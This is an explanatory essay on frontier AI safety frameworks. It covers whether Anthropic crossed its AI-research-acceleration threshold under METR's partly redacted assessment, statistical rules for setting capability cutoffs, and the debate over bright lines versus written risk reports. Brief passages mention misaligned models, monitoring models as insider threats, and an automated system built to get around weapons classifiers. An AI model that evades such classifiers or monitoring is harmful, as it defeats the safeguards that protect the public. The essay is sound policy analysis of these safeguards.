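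If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone has made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues reach. Anthropic could then correctly report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work, even though its overall pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. The policy requires only the overall pace to double.

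Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the estimate doesn't measure the pace of progress. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run, or run ten quick experiments and learn nothing useful.

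Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives a simple model connecting the two numbers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

In the policy's example, extra computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain per year. If computing power keeps growing as before, an 81-fold gain requires methods to improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2 to 3 times.

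Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times, close to the 12 in the staff polls.

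The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a rough model and an emoji poll could easily agree by chance. The model is more useful for estimating how much a given increase in labor would speed up progress. If AI doubled the researchers' labor, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. So a company could see large gains in productivity and still be far from the threshold.

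### The redacted evidence

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI. Mowshowitz says it also includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

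Anthropic's justification has some merit, since a detailed account of what made the company faster could help competitors speed up too. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR kept control of its conclusions, could disclose where the redactions affected them, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

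Full publication might not have settled the question either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public benchmarks. He also points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read it into ambiguous data. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

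### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra took these findings to satisfy the two conditions.

The argument about cause is strong. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and an estimate of 80 percent meets that standard even if it is well off. The argument about pace is a closer call. METR's central figure is at the threshold, not above it, the range extends down to 1.3, and the period METR used as a baseline may not contain the fastest sustained pace. Cotra's reading is fair for October, when a full year of faster progress was available, but for July it depends more on the word "expect".

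Anthropic's position changed within about a week. In early November, in the registration statement US companies file before selling shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. In a stock-market filing the next day, it treated the threshold as met, based on models it expected to have in the future.

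The last two statements are compatible. A system card assesses one model, while the pace of progress is measured across a series of models, and the policy lets Anthropic count progress it expects but has not yet observed. The outcome therefore depended on a forecast rather than on the small gap between 1.97 and 2.

The audience may also have made a difference. Under US securities law, a company can be liable to investors if it leaves a material risk out of a registration statement, so it is safer to disclose too much than too little. If a company finds in a safety report that it has crossed a threshold, it takes on new obligations and gains no legal protection.

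### What crossing it required

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy lists several things the company plans to do at this level:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats, including from employees and from the models themselves
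- assess its models' behavior and goals systematically
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program together
- publish the state of all this in its risk reports, with outside review

Most of these come from Anthropic's safety roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry at this threshold. Developers should have a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use the models, or stolen copies of them, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that even the chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

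Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It aims to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Another commitment applies if Anthropic has a model over this threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. Clear evidence of such a lead would be hard to find while OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength.

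The firmest obligation is outside review. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must send at least one independent reviewer any risk report that covers the model and omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees every section, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

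Anthropic had already voluntarily given METR a private version of its August report, so an estimate of 2.03 instead of 1.97 might have changed little in practice that summer. But the duty begins only when Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. A company less willing to accept outside review could have truthfully reported "below 2" without revealing how close the estimate was.

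## Setting a cutoff that can be defended

Suppose a developer counts a model as over a capability threshold if it would solve at least 50 percent of a certain kind of task. The developer can test only 100 of those tasks, so it also needs a cutoff, a score low enough to justify treating the model as below the threshold. If the cutoff is any score under 50, a model exactly at the threshold has a 46 percent chance of going without the required safeguards. Better ways of choosing the cutoff have existed for decades, mostly in engineering standards and drug trials.

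### Which success rate

The developer first has to say what the 50 percent is a percentage of. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics, released in February 2026, says a score can stand for either benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

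A capability threshold concerns the model's success rate across a wider population of tasks, since an attacker won't be working through the developer's test questions. The developer therefore has to describe that population, for instance the laboratory problems a novice would meet while growing a virus, and draw its test tasks from it at random. The success rate also depends on the mix of problems. If a model solves 80 percent of one kind and 20 percent of another, its overall success rate is 50 percent when the two are equally common and 56 percent when the first kind makes up 60 percent of the total.

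Balancing the test by how hard the tasks look to people may not help. NIST estimated the difficulty of a set of science questions from the results of 22 leading models, and its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty ratings that the question writers had assigned.

The definition must also specify who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes developers for often leaving it unclear whether a threshold refers to the model's raw ability or to what a novice or an expert could do with it. A usable definition might be "the share of these problems that a novice solves with the model's help, in up to five attempts, using the best software we can build." This wording is clumsy, but two teams measuring it could expect to get the same answer.

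### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is over the threshold. F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. The expected costs of the two decisions are:

treat the model as below: p × M

treat the model as over: (1 − p) × F

Adding safeguards has the lower expected loss when p, the probability that the model is over the threshold, is greater than F / (F + M). Here F is the loss from adding safeguards to a model that is under the threshold, and M is the loss from failing to add them to a model that is over it. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards only when the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add them when the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent.

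This 5 percent follows from the relative harms of the two possible errors, and it would be 1 percent if the ratio of those harms were 99 to 1. It does not come from the usual 5 percent significance level, which researchers use by convention.

Other industries start from the harm they are prepared to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The paper recommends that AI companies set similar limits and use them to help set capability thresholds. It advises against relying mainly on the risk limits, because estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable.

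### A guard band of nine points

The developer can now convert the 5 percent into a maximum passing score. If it treats every true success rate as equally likely before the test, a model that succeeds on 41 of 100 tasks has about a 3.7 percent chance of being over the threshold, and one that succeeds on 42 has about a 5.6 percent chance, so the highest passing score is 41. Requiring the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval to be below 50 percent gives the same cutoff. With 400 tasks, the highest passing score is 183, or just under 46 percent.

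The gap between the threshold and the passing score is a guard band. It is 9 points wide with 100 tasks and a little over 4 with 400. Engineers use guard bands when they check whether a product meets a specification, and *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to set them. According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision without a guard band can reach 50 percent for an item that measures very close to the limit. The guide's term for having no guard band is "shared risk", because the producer and the customer both bear the mistakes. A common standard for manufactured parts uses a band of two standard errors, which would be 10 points with 100 tasks.

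A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2 percent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. This protects the driver, which is reasonable when the state is making the accusation. A developer that waits for a score significantly above 50 percent before adding safeguards gives its own model the same protection.

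If a model scores from 42 to 58, the developer can't tell which side of the threshold it is on and, under the cost rule, should apply safeguards.

Guard bands also reject some good products. In another of the guide's examples, 10 percent of the resistors a machine makes are out of specification, and the maker tests each one with a small guard band. Of 100 resistors, the maker ships 84, one of which is bad, and throws out 16, seven of which are good. The maker loses more good resistors if the machine makes more of them close to the limit. Leading AI models are often close to a limit, because each tends to be a little better than the last.

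### What more tasks buy

An operating characteristic curve shows how often a rule would pass items at each level of true quality. Factories use it to choose how many items to inspect. The table gives points on the curve for the rule above, with the passing score for each test size.

| True success rate | Chance of clearance, 100 tasks (41 or fewer) | 400 tasks (183 or fewer) | 1,600 tasks (766 or fewer) |
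|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 62% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 45% | 24% | 64% | 99% |
| 48% | 10% | 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The bottom two rows hardly change with the size of the test, because the guard band holds the risk of a miss at 5 percent or less. Extra tasks mainly help models that are really below the threshold.

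Without the guard band, a model at 45 percent would pass a 100-task test 82 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. But a model at 55 percent would also pass more often, 13 percent of the time instead of about 0.3 percent. Publishing a curve like this before testing would show outsiders both error rates without revealing any test questions.

### Lessons from drug trials

Drug companies sometimes want to sell a medicine that is cheaper or gentler than the standard treatment and works about as well. Finding no significant difference between the two wouldn't establish that they work about equally well, so the company runs a non-inferiority trial. It sets a margin in advance, which is the largest loss of effectiveness that doctors could accept. The trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. An equivalence trial has a margin on both sides.

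These trials have a weakness that carries over to AI. When patients in an ordinary trial skip their pills, a good drug looks less effective, so the company has an incentive to run the trial carefully. In a non-inferiority trial, skipped pills make the two drugs look more alike, which is the result the company wants. Weak elicitation has the same effect under a guard band, because it lowers the model's score and makes clearance more likely. Drug regulators therefore look for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference, such as the standard drug working as well as it did in earlier studies. A developer could similarly run an older model, whose best score it already knows, through the new test setup. If the older model falls short of that score, the new model's low score is weak evidence that it lacks the capability being tested.

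The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". This comparison is much like a non-inferiority test.

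Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model is less than 5 points better than an earlier one, and the two are in fact equally good. Even if both models take the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs about 620 tasks for an 80 percent chance of succeeding. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error in this comparison but gives no figure.

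Repeated comparisons can also drift if the baseline changes with each new model. The Code limits this by requiring that the reference model either went through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. Safety policies that compare each model with existing AI systems have less protection against this drift. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that such comparisons can gradually make an intolerable level of risk seem normal.

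### Stopping early

A fixed test of 400 tasks is wasteful for a model that solves hardly any of them. The developer could instead check the results after every 100 tasks and stop if the model is clearly below the threshold. Each extra check adds to the chance of wrongly clearing a model, so the developer would need stricter limits than for a single test.

A sequential design sets those limits in advance. The developer could clear the model at 39 or fewer successes out of 100, 84 out of 200, 131 out of 300 or 178 out of 400, and the total chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold would stay under 5 percent. A model with a true rate of 35 percent would pass at the first look about 83 percent of the time, saving three-quarters of the work. The drawback is that a model not cleared by the third look would need 178 or fewer successes out of 400 to pass, rather than the 183 allowed by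 a single test at 400.

Some methods need no schedule. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with false answers rather than dangerous abilities, describes a method that keeps sampling until a confidence interval falls entirely on one side of the limit. The interval is meant to hold at every sample size, so the tester can stop at any moment. By the paper's formula, it extends about 17 points on each side after 100 tasks, so with a 50 percent limit the developer could clear a model at that point only if it had 33 successes or fewer. If a model's success rate is very close to 50 percent, the test might continue indefinitely. The developer would have to set a maximum number of tasks in advance and treat an unresolved model as over the threshold.

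Some adaptive methods lack this protection. They save money by choosing the most informative questions as they go, but *CELEUS* (2026) points out that their intervals may fail if the tester checks them repeatedly and stops when the results look right.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes software published by the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a question, or a whole set of questions, once the estimate is precise enough or is no longer getting noticeably more precise. Pilditch tried it in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten planned runs of each. It would have avoided 57 to 97 percent of the runs, or 59 to 84 percent for questions with a right or wrong answer. Scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

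Stopping on precision rather than on the score gives a developer less opportunity to end testing when the result happens to be favorable. But the program doesn't account for where the threshold is. A change of 2.2 points is harmless for a model at 20 percent but could move a model at 42 percent across the threshold. Pilditch suggests using the savings to test the boundaries of a model's capabilities and rare events, which in this example would mean more tasks for the models closest to the cutoff.

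A program can easily stop before a rare success occurs. To guard against this, Pilditch's software treats the interval as five times its actual width when the estimated success rate is under 1 percent, so it runs for longer. A separate set of simulations tested this rule, but the nine main experiments did not, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

### Allowing for progress before the next test

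A model's score can rise after the test through better software or further training. If it could gain 2 points a month and the next test is six months away, the developer has to show that the model is below 38 percent today. The highest passing score then falls from 41 to 29 tasks solved on a 100-task test, and from 183 to 135 on a 400-task test.

Adding tasks to the test doesn't shrink this part of the margin. Testing every three months would halve it and raise the passing score with 400 tasks to 159. In this example, a developer would gain more by testing twice as often than by going from 100 tasks to 400.

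Samwald and colleagues wrote a safety margin into the EU Code. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, poor elicitation and safeguards that fail. It should also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. Few developers could do that well at present, because they seldom find out whether an earlier assessment was right. A developer also has to explain its margin to the EU's AI Office and say under what foreseeable conditions its case would no longer hold.

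### Deciding before the scores arrive

All of these error rates assume that the developer chose the rule before it saw the results. To hold itself to that, it could deposit a short plan with an outside body, covering:

- the population of tasks, how many to draw, and how many attempts to allow
- the passing score and the rule for combining several tests
- the least elicitation effort that counts, in staff time, tools and computing power
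- the grounds for throwing out a task or repeating a test, which must be the same for high and low scores

The elicitation effort should be a minimum, because testers who discover a better setup halfway through ought to use it, on fresh tasks.

The EU Code does some of this. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy center, explains that developers may choose how much risk to accept but must define their risk tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust them just before a release. The Code still allows a developer to update its framework if it records how and why. It also requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as the relevant attackers could, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

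Keeping the tasks secret also matters, because a model may have seen published tasks in training and a developer could tune its model to them. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary program that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The program is a working example of the method, but so far it does not test for dangerous capabilities.

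An outside body could go further and run the test itself, or repeat it with new tasks. If the developer and the outside body each use 100 tasks, and the model must succeed on 41 or fewer in each test, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent will pass both only about 39 percent of the time. If they combine their results and allow 87 successes out of 200, it will pass about 86 percent of the time, and a model at the threshold will still pass less than 5 percent of the time. Combining is the better rule as long as the two scores are reasonably close. If they differ by more than about 14 points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One team has probably drawn out more of the model's ability, so the higher score is the one to use.

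The EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires outside evaluation by default. Besides the exception for similarly safe models, it exempts a developer that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Some tests are too dangerous to publish. For research papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material and that the public get a summary. If that is impossible, researchers could still mention the result but couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. This is a sensible standard for system cards too, although a research conference can't impose it on them.

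### Pooling several tests

A developer often has several small tests of the same ability. Suppose a model takes four tests of 100 tasks each and solves 41, 44, 38 and 45. Only two of these scores are low enough on their own. But the scores vary no more than we would expect by chance, so the developer can reasonably treat them as one test with 168 successes out of 400, which is well below the limit of 183.

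Now suppose the last score is 60. The total is exactly 183, so simple pooling would clear a model that did very well on one of the four tests. A hierarchical model handles both cases. It assumes that the tests have different true success rates spread around a common average, estimates the spread from the data, and moves each score towards the average by an amount that depends on the spread:

adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

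w = variance between tests ÷ (variance between tests + sampling variance)

In the first case, the estimated variance between tests is zero, so w is zero and every test gets an adjusted score of 42, the average. In the second case, w is about 0.74 and the fourth test's adjusted score is about 56. That is clearly above the threshold, so the developer would not clear the model.

An estimate of the spread from four tests is unreliable, though, and if it is too low, the method will hide a real peak. This is a reason to pool only tests that measure the same ability, and to look at the separate scores as well.

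Both government bodies favor this approach. The UK institute's software uses a hierarchical model to combine questions, and NIST found that a related method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The intervals are narrower because the method makes extra assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

The same analysis can help a developer decide whether to spend more on new questions or on repeated runs. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On one, which involved reading simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others, so adding questions would help relatively more. On the other, which involved spotting invalid arguments, they were less consistent when a question was repeated, so adding runs would help relatively more.

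### How close developers come

No major developer's published policy combines all these pieces. Google's alert thresholds work like a guard band of unstated width. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was also a guard band, but Anthropic has since dropped it. Kasirzadeh (2024) had argued in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* for making that buffer larger, so that models would move to a higher safety level at a lower estimated risk.

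xAI came closest to publishing a numerical rule. Its August 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how well a model refuses, not what it knows, but the same arithmetic applies. With 200 questions, a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 20 would answer fewer than ten, and so pass, about 45 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was lower, xAI would have to set the limit at four. The Future of Life Institute, which compared developers' policies in November 2025, noted that xAI had not tied the figure to any particular threat or safeguard.

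Official guidance covers part of the problem. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft advises testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to draw conclusions beyond what a benchmark covers. The EU Code leaves developers to decide what chance of a miss is acceptable, and that chance determines the width of a guard band.

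### Disputed costs, prior beliefs and bad proxies

People can disagree widely about the cost of a miss. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million, which is wasted if the model is safe, and the catastrophe they would prevent would cost $1 trillion. The cost of a miss is then the expected damage minus the $50 million saved. The table shows how the rule changes with the chance that a dangerous model without safeguards causes the catastrophe.

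| Chance of catastrophe after a miss | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Add safeguards if the probability exceeds | Highest passing score out of 100 | Chance of clearing a model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 3 | 25% | 46 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 5% | 41 | 62% |
| 1 in 200 | 99 | 1% | 38 | 38% |

A 25-fold disagreement about the danger moves the passing score by only 8 points, so the developer doesn't need an exact figure to choose a reasonable cutoff. But those 8 points matter a great deal to a company whose model scores 40 percent, and no test can show which row is right. Koessler and colleagues add that people also disagree about how to weigh harms against benefits, and about how much, if at all, the expense of safeguards should count. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide. Kasirzadeh similarly points out that without a clear justification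 for the death tolls and damages that define a catastrophe, a company could argue for whichever numbers put its own model at a lower level.

Prior beliefs matter most when there are few data. The score of 41 gave about a 4 percent probability that the model was over the threshold because the developer began by assuming all success rates were equally likely. If the developer had instead assumed a true rate of 53 percent, give or take 5, because recent trends suggested it, the same score would have given a probability of about 20 percent. An optimistic developer that expected 35 percent, give or take 5, could put the probability below 1 percent for a model that scored 46, and clear it. With 400 tasks and a score of 41 percent, the probability would be well under 1 percent under either the equal-likelihood or the trend-based assumption. For small tests, the developer could commit to clearing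 a model only if it passes under both of those assumptions.

A guard band for random error doesn't protect against a test that measures the wrong thing or measures it badly. OIML's guide assumes that engineers have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. If weak elicitation makes a model with a true rate of 60 percent perform like one at 40, the rule will clear it 62 percent of the time with 100 tasks and 99 percent of the time with 400. The developer could allow for a 20-point shortfall by lowering the passing score to 22 out of 100, but only if it knew roughly how large the shortfall was. These calculations also don't show that a model becomes dangerous at 50 percent rather than at 30 or 70.

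## Whether to keep bright lines at all

A developer might question whether to draw a fixed line at all if nobody can show that a model becomes dangerous at 50 percent rather than at 30 or 70. It could instead weigh all the evidence about each model and choose safeguards to match, as Anthropic has increasingly done since February 2026.

### The case for fixed lines

A developer that sets a threshold early decides how much danger to accept when it has no finished model waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that criteria chosen in advance make this harder. Their point is about limits on risk, but it applies equally to limits on capability.

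Outsiders can also check a fixed line more easily than a judgment. Anyone who knows the cutoff and the score can tell whether a company kept its promise, while a company that promises only to use good judgment can defend almost any decision. But developers seldom publish both numbers, so outsiders have had little chance to check.

Bright lines can also help rival companies and governments coordinate. In 2024, 16 companies committed in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections.

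In its February 2026 review, Anthropic credited its first policy, written in 2023, with pushing it to build better safeguards, especially its biological-weapons classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of that first version, and some companies built similar classifiers. Anthropic had hoped for most of these effects when it wrote the policy. But the thresholds did little to create agreement about risk, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The review's praise is more convincing than its criticism because Anthropic was announcing looser commitments at the time, and the praise counts against that change.

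The safeguards for more capable models posed a different problem. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic also argued that the burdensome consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a line had given it a reason not to do so.

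### Graded responses

A developer could make each error less serious by strengthening its safeguards in steps. Suppose it divides the safeguards into five equal parts and adds one part when a model's score on 100 tasks reaches 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A model with a true success rate of 52 percent should get three parts. It has about a 31 percent chance of scoring below 50 and getting too few, usually two. With a single line at 50, the same score would leave it with no safeguards.

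| True success rate | Single line: chance of the wrong safeguards | Five steps: chance of the wrong safeguards | Five steps: average error, as a share of all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18% | 32% | 6% |
| 52% | 31% | 38% | 8% |
| 70% | Almost never | 45% | 9% |

Steps make errors smaller but more common. They also produce errors for models that a single line would almost always classify correctly, such as the one at 70 percent.

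A partial safeguard may also provide disproportionately little protection. If a classifier blocks 60 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once. If it blocks 99 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. Graduated steps suit measures that come in degrees, such as how many people can use a model or which features they can use. OpenAI, for example, initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

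### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets limits on the severity and likelihood of harm directly, instead of using a model's ability as a proxy. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, as in many industries, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That typically means adding protections until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics consider this standard vague.

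Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. Risk thresholds let a developer express the risks from hacking and from biological weapons in the same units, and notice if it is spending far more to prevent one than the other. The developer can also account for factors that a capability test leaves out, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could respond.

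The yearly risk of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate. Suppose a developer calculates it by multiplying four quantities: the number of attempts, the share that would use its model, how much the model would raise their chance of success, and the chance that a success becomes a catastrophe. If the developer knows each quantity only to within a factor of five either way, and the errors are independent, it knows the product to within a factor of about 25. If its estimate is 1 in 100,000, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2.5 million. Under the British nuclear limits, that range runs from unacceptable to broadly acceptable.

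A company would also have an incentive to game the calculation instead of the test, by choosing assumptions that gave a low risk estimate. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Even a rough estimate could help a developer explain why it set a capability threshold at 50 percent rather than 30.

### Written arguments about risk

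Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has relied more on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They describe what its models can do, how the models might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and they assess the overall risk. In its August report, Anthropic based its assessment of misaligned models (those with harmful tendencies of their own) on eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations, an overall judgment and Claude's review of the assessment. A company making this kind of argument can use evidence that no cutoff would capture, such as its experience with earlier models and the quality of its monitoring.

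It also depends heavily on how readers interpret words. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about, and "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe if the models did. If those phrases mean 1 percent and 60 percent, the chance that a model has such misalignment and the protections fail is 0.4 percent. If they mean 5 percent and 50 percent, it is 2.5 percent, about six times as high. Two readers could therefore accept both statements and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable.

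Two GovAI researchers, giving their own views, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards in time. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would attract the same scrutiny.

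The researchers became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic's old promise to pause had always included an exception, which the policy's second version widened to cover rivals that were about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. The researchers had also doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred that it be open about its constraints than make a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards, and its new reports would cover some models that only its own staff could use. The researchers' main remaining concern was that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested firm commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

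Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of those self-graded goals, matching its bug bounty participants, on October 6, almost three months early. It based this on comparing an automated system for getting around its weapons classifiers with several months of bounty results. The goal was useful because it was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, unlike many safety commitments, but its value was limited because Anthropic both ran the comparison and graded it.

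A harsher criticism applies to both thresholds and written arguments. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five developers' frameworks as of March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay, but the three writers speak only for themselves. They expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligent AI at the current level of understanding, but argue that the frameworks also fail by the ordinary standards of other industries.

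Collman and his co-authors mainly object that developers treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it is only the least. Where Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". They also object that developers list the dangers they can foresee without estimating the danger from everything else. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, yet left out highly persuasive AI because it did not understand it well enough. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the chances of false alarms and misses, and the risk it is willing to accept.

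Some of this is out of date. OpenAI has replaced the framework they reviewed, and Anthropic now gives an overall assessment of risk and argues explicitly that it has considered enough threats. But the assessment is still largely in words. The demand for numbers is compatible with the warning from Koessler and colleagues that such estimates are unreliable, because a rough published estimate gives critics something definite to dispute even before it is good enough to decide a release.

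Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that written arguments can stop a dangerous release, because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgment without a principled basis while the company pressed to continue, and they might approve dangerous models. Even a perfect forecast of the harm from releasing a model would not cover the theft of the company's methods, and it might come too late for the company to stop in time.

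Westover would instead limit the inputs to AI research, for instance by excluding models less than six months old or capping the computing power companies use for it. These limits are bright lines too, but an auditor can check a model's age or a company's computing use without estimating a model's abilities. But they slow down safe work as much as dangerous work.

### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), two of which some news reports conflated. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Separately, the company had postponed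 pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that pretraining moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

Anthropic wanted to use the six-week delay to better protect the next model's weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Amodei might extend it. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve future ones.

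Most of these decisions seem to have come from a broader judgment. Amodei cited the quality of the classifiers, security and alignment, not a crossed threshold. Anthropic had declared its research threshold met only weeks earlier, but that threshold did not require it to stop training or releasing models. The threshold is most closely related to the 14-day wait, which also concerns AI speeding up AI research, and Constantin notes that the two came close together.

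The release pause still follows the logic of the old policy, since Anthropic judged that more capable models needed better classifiers and held the models back until it had those classifiers. But Anthropic has published no standard for such a pause, so outsiders could not have predicted it and cannot tell when it should end.

Anthropic may have had other motives for pausing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just listed its shares and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. The shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. That doesn't show why Anthropic paused, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

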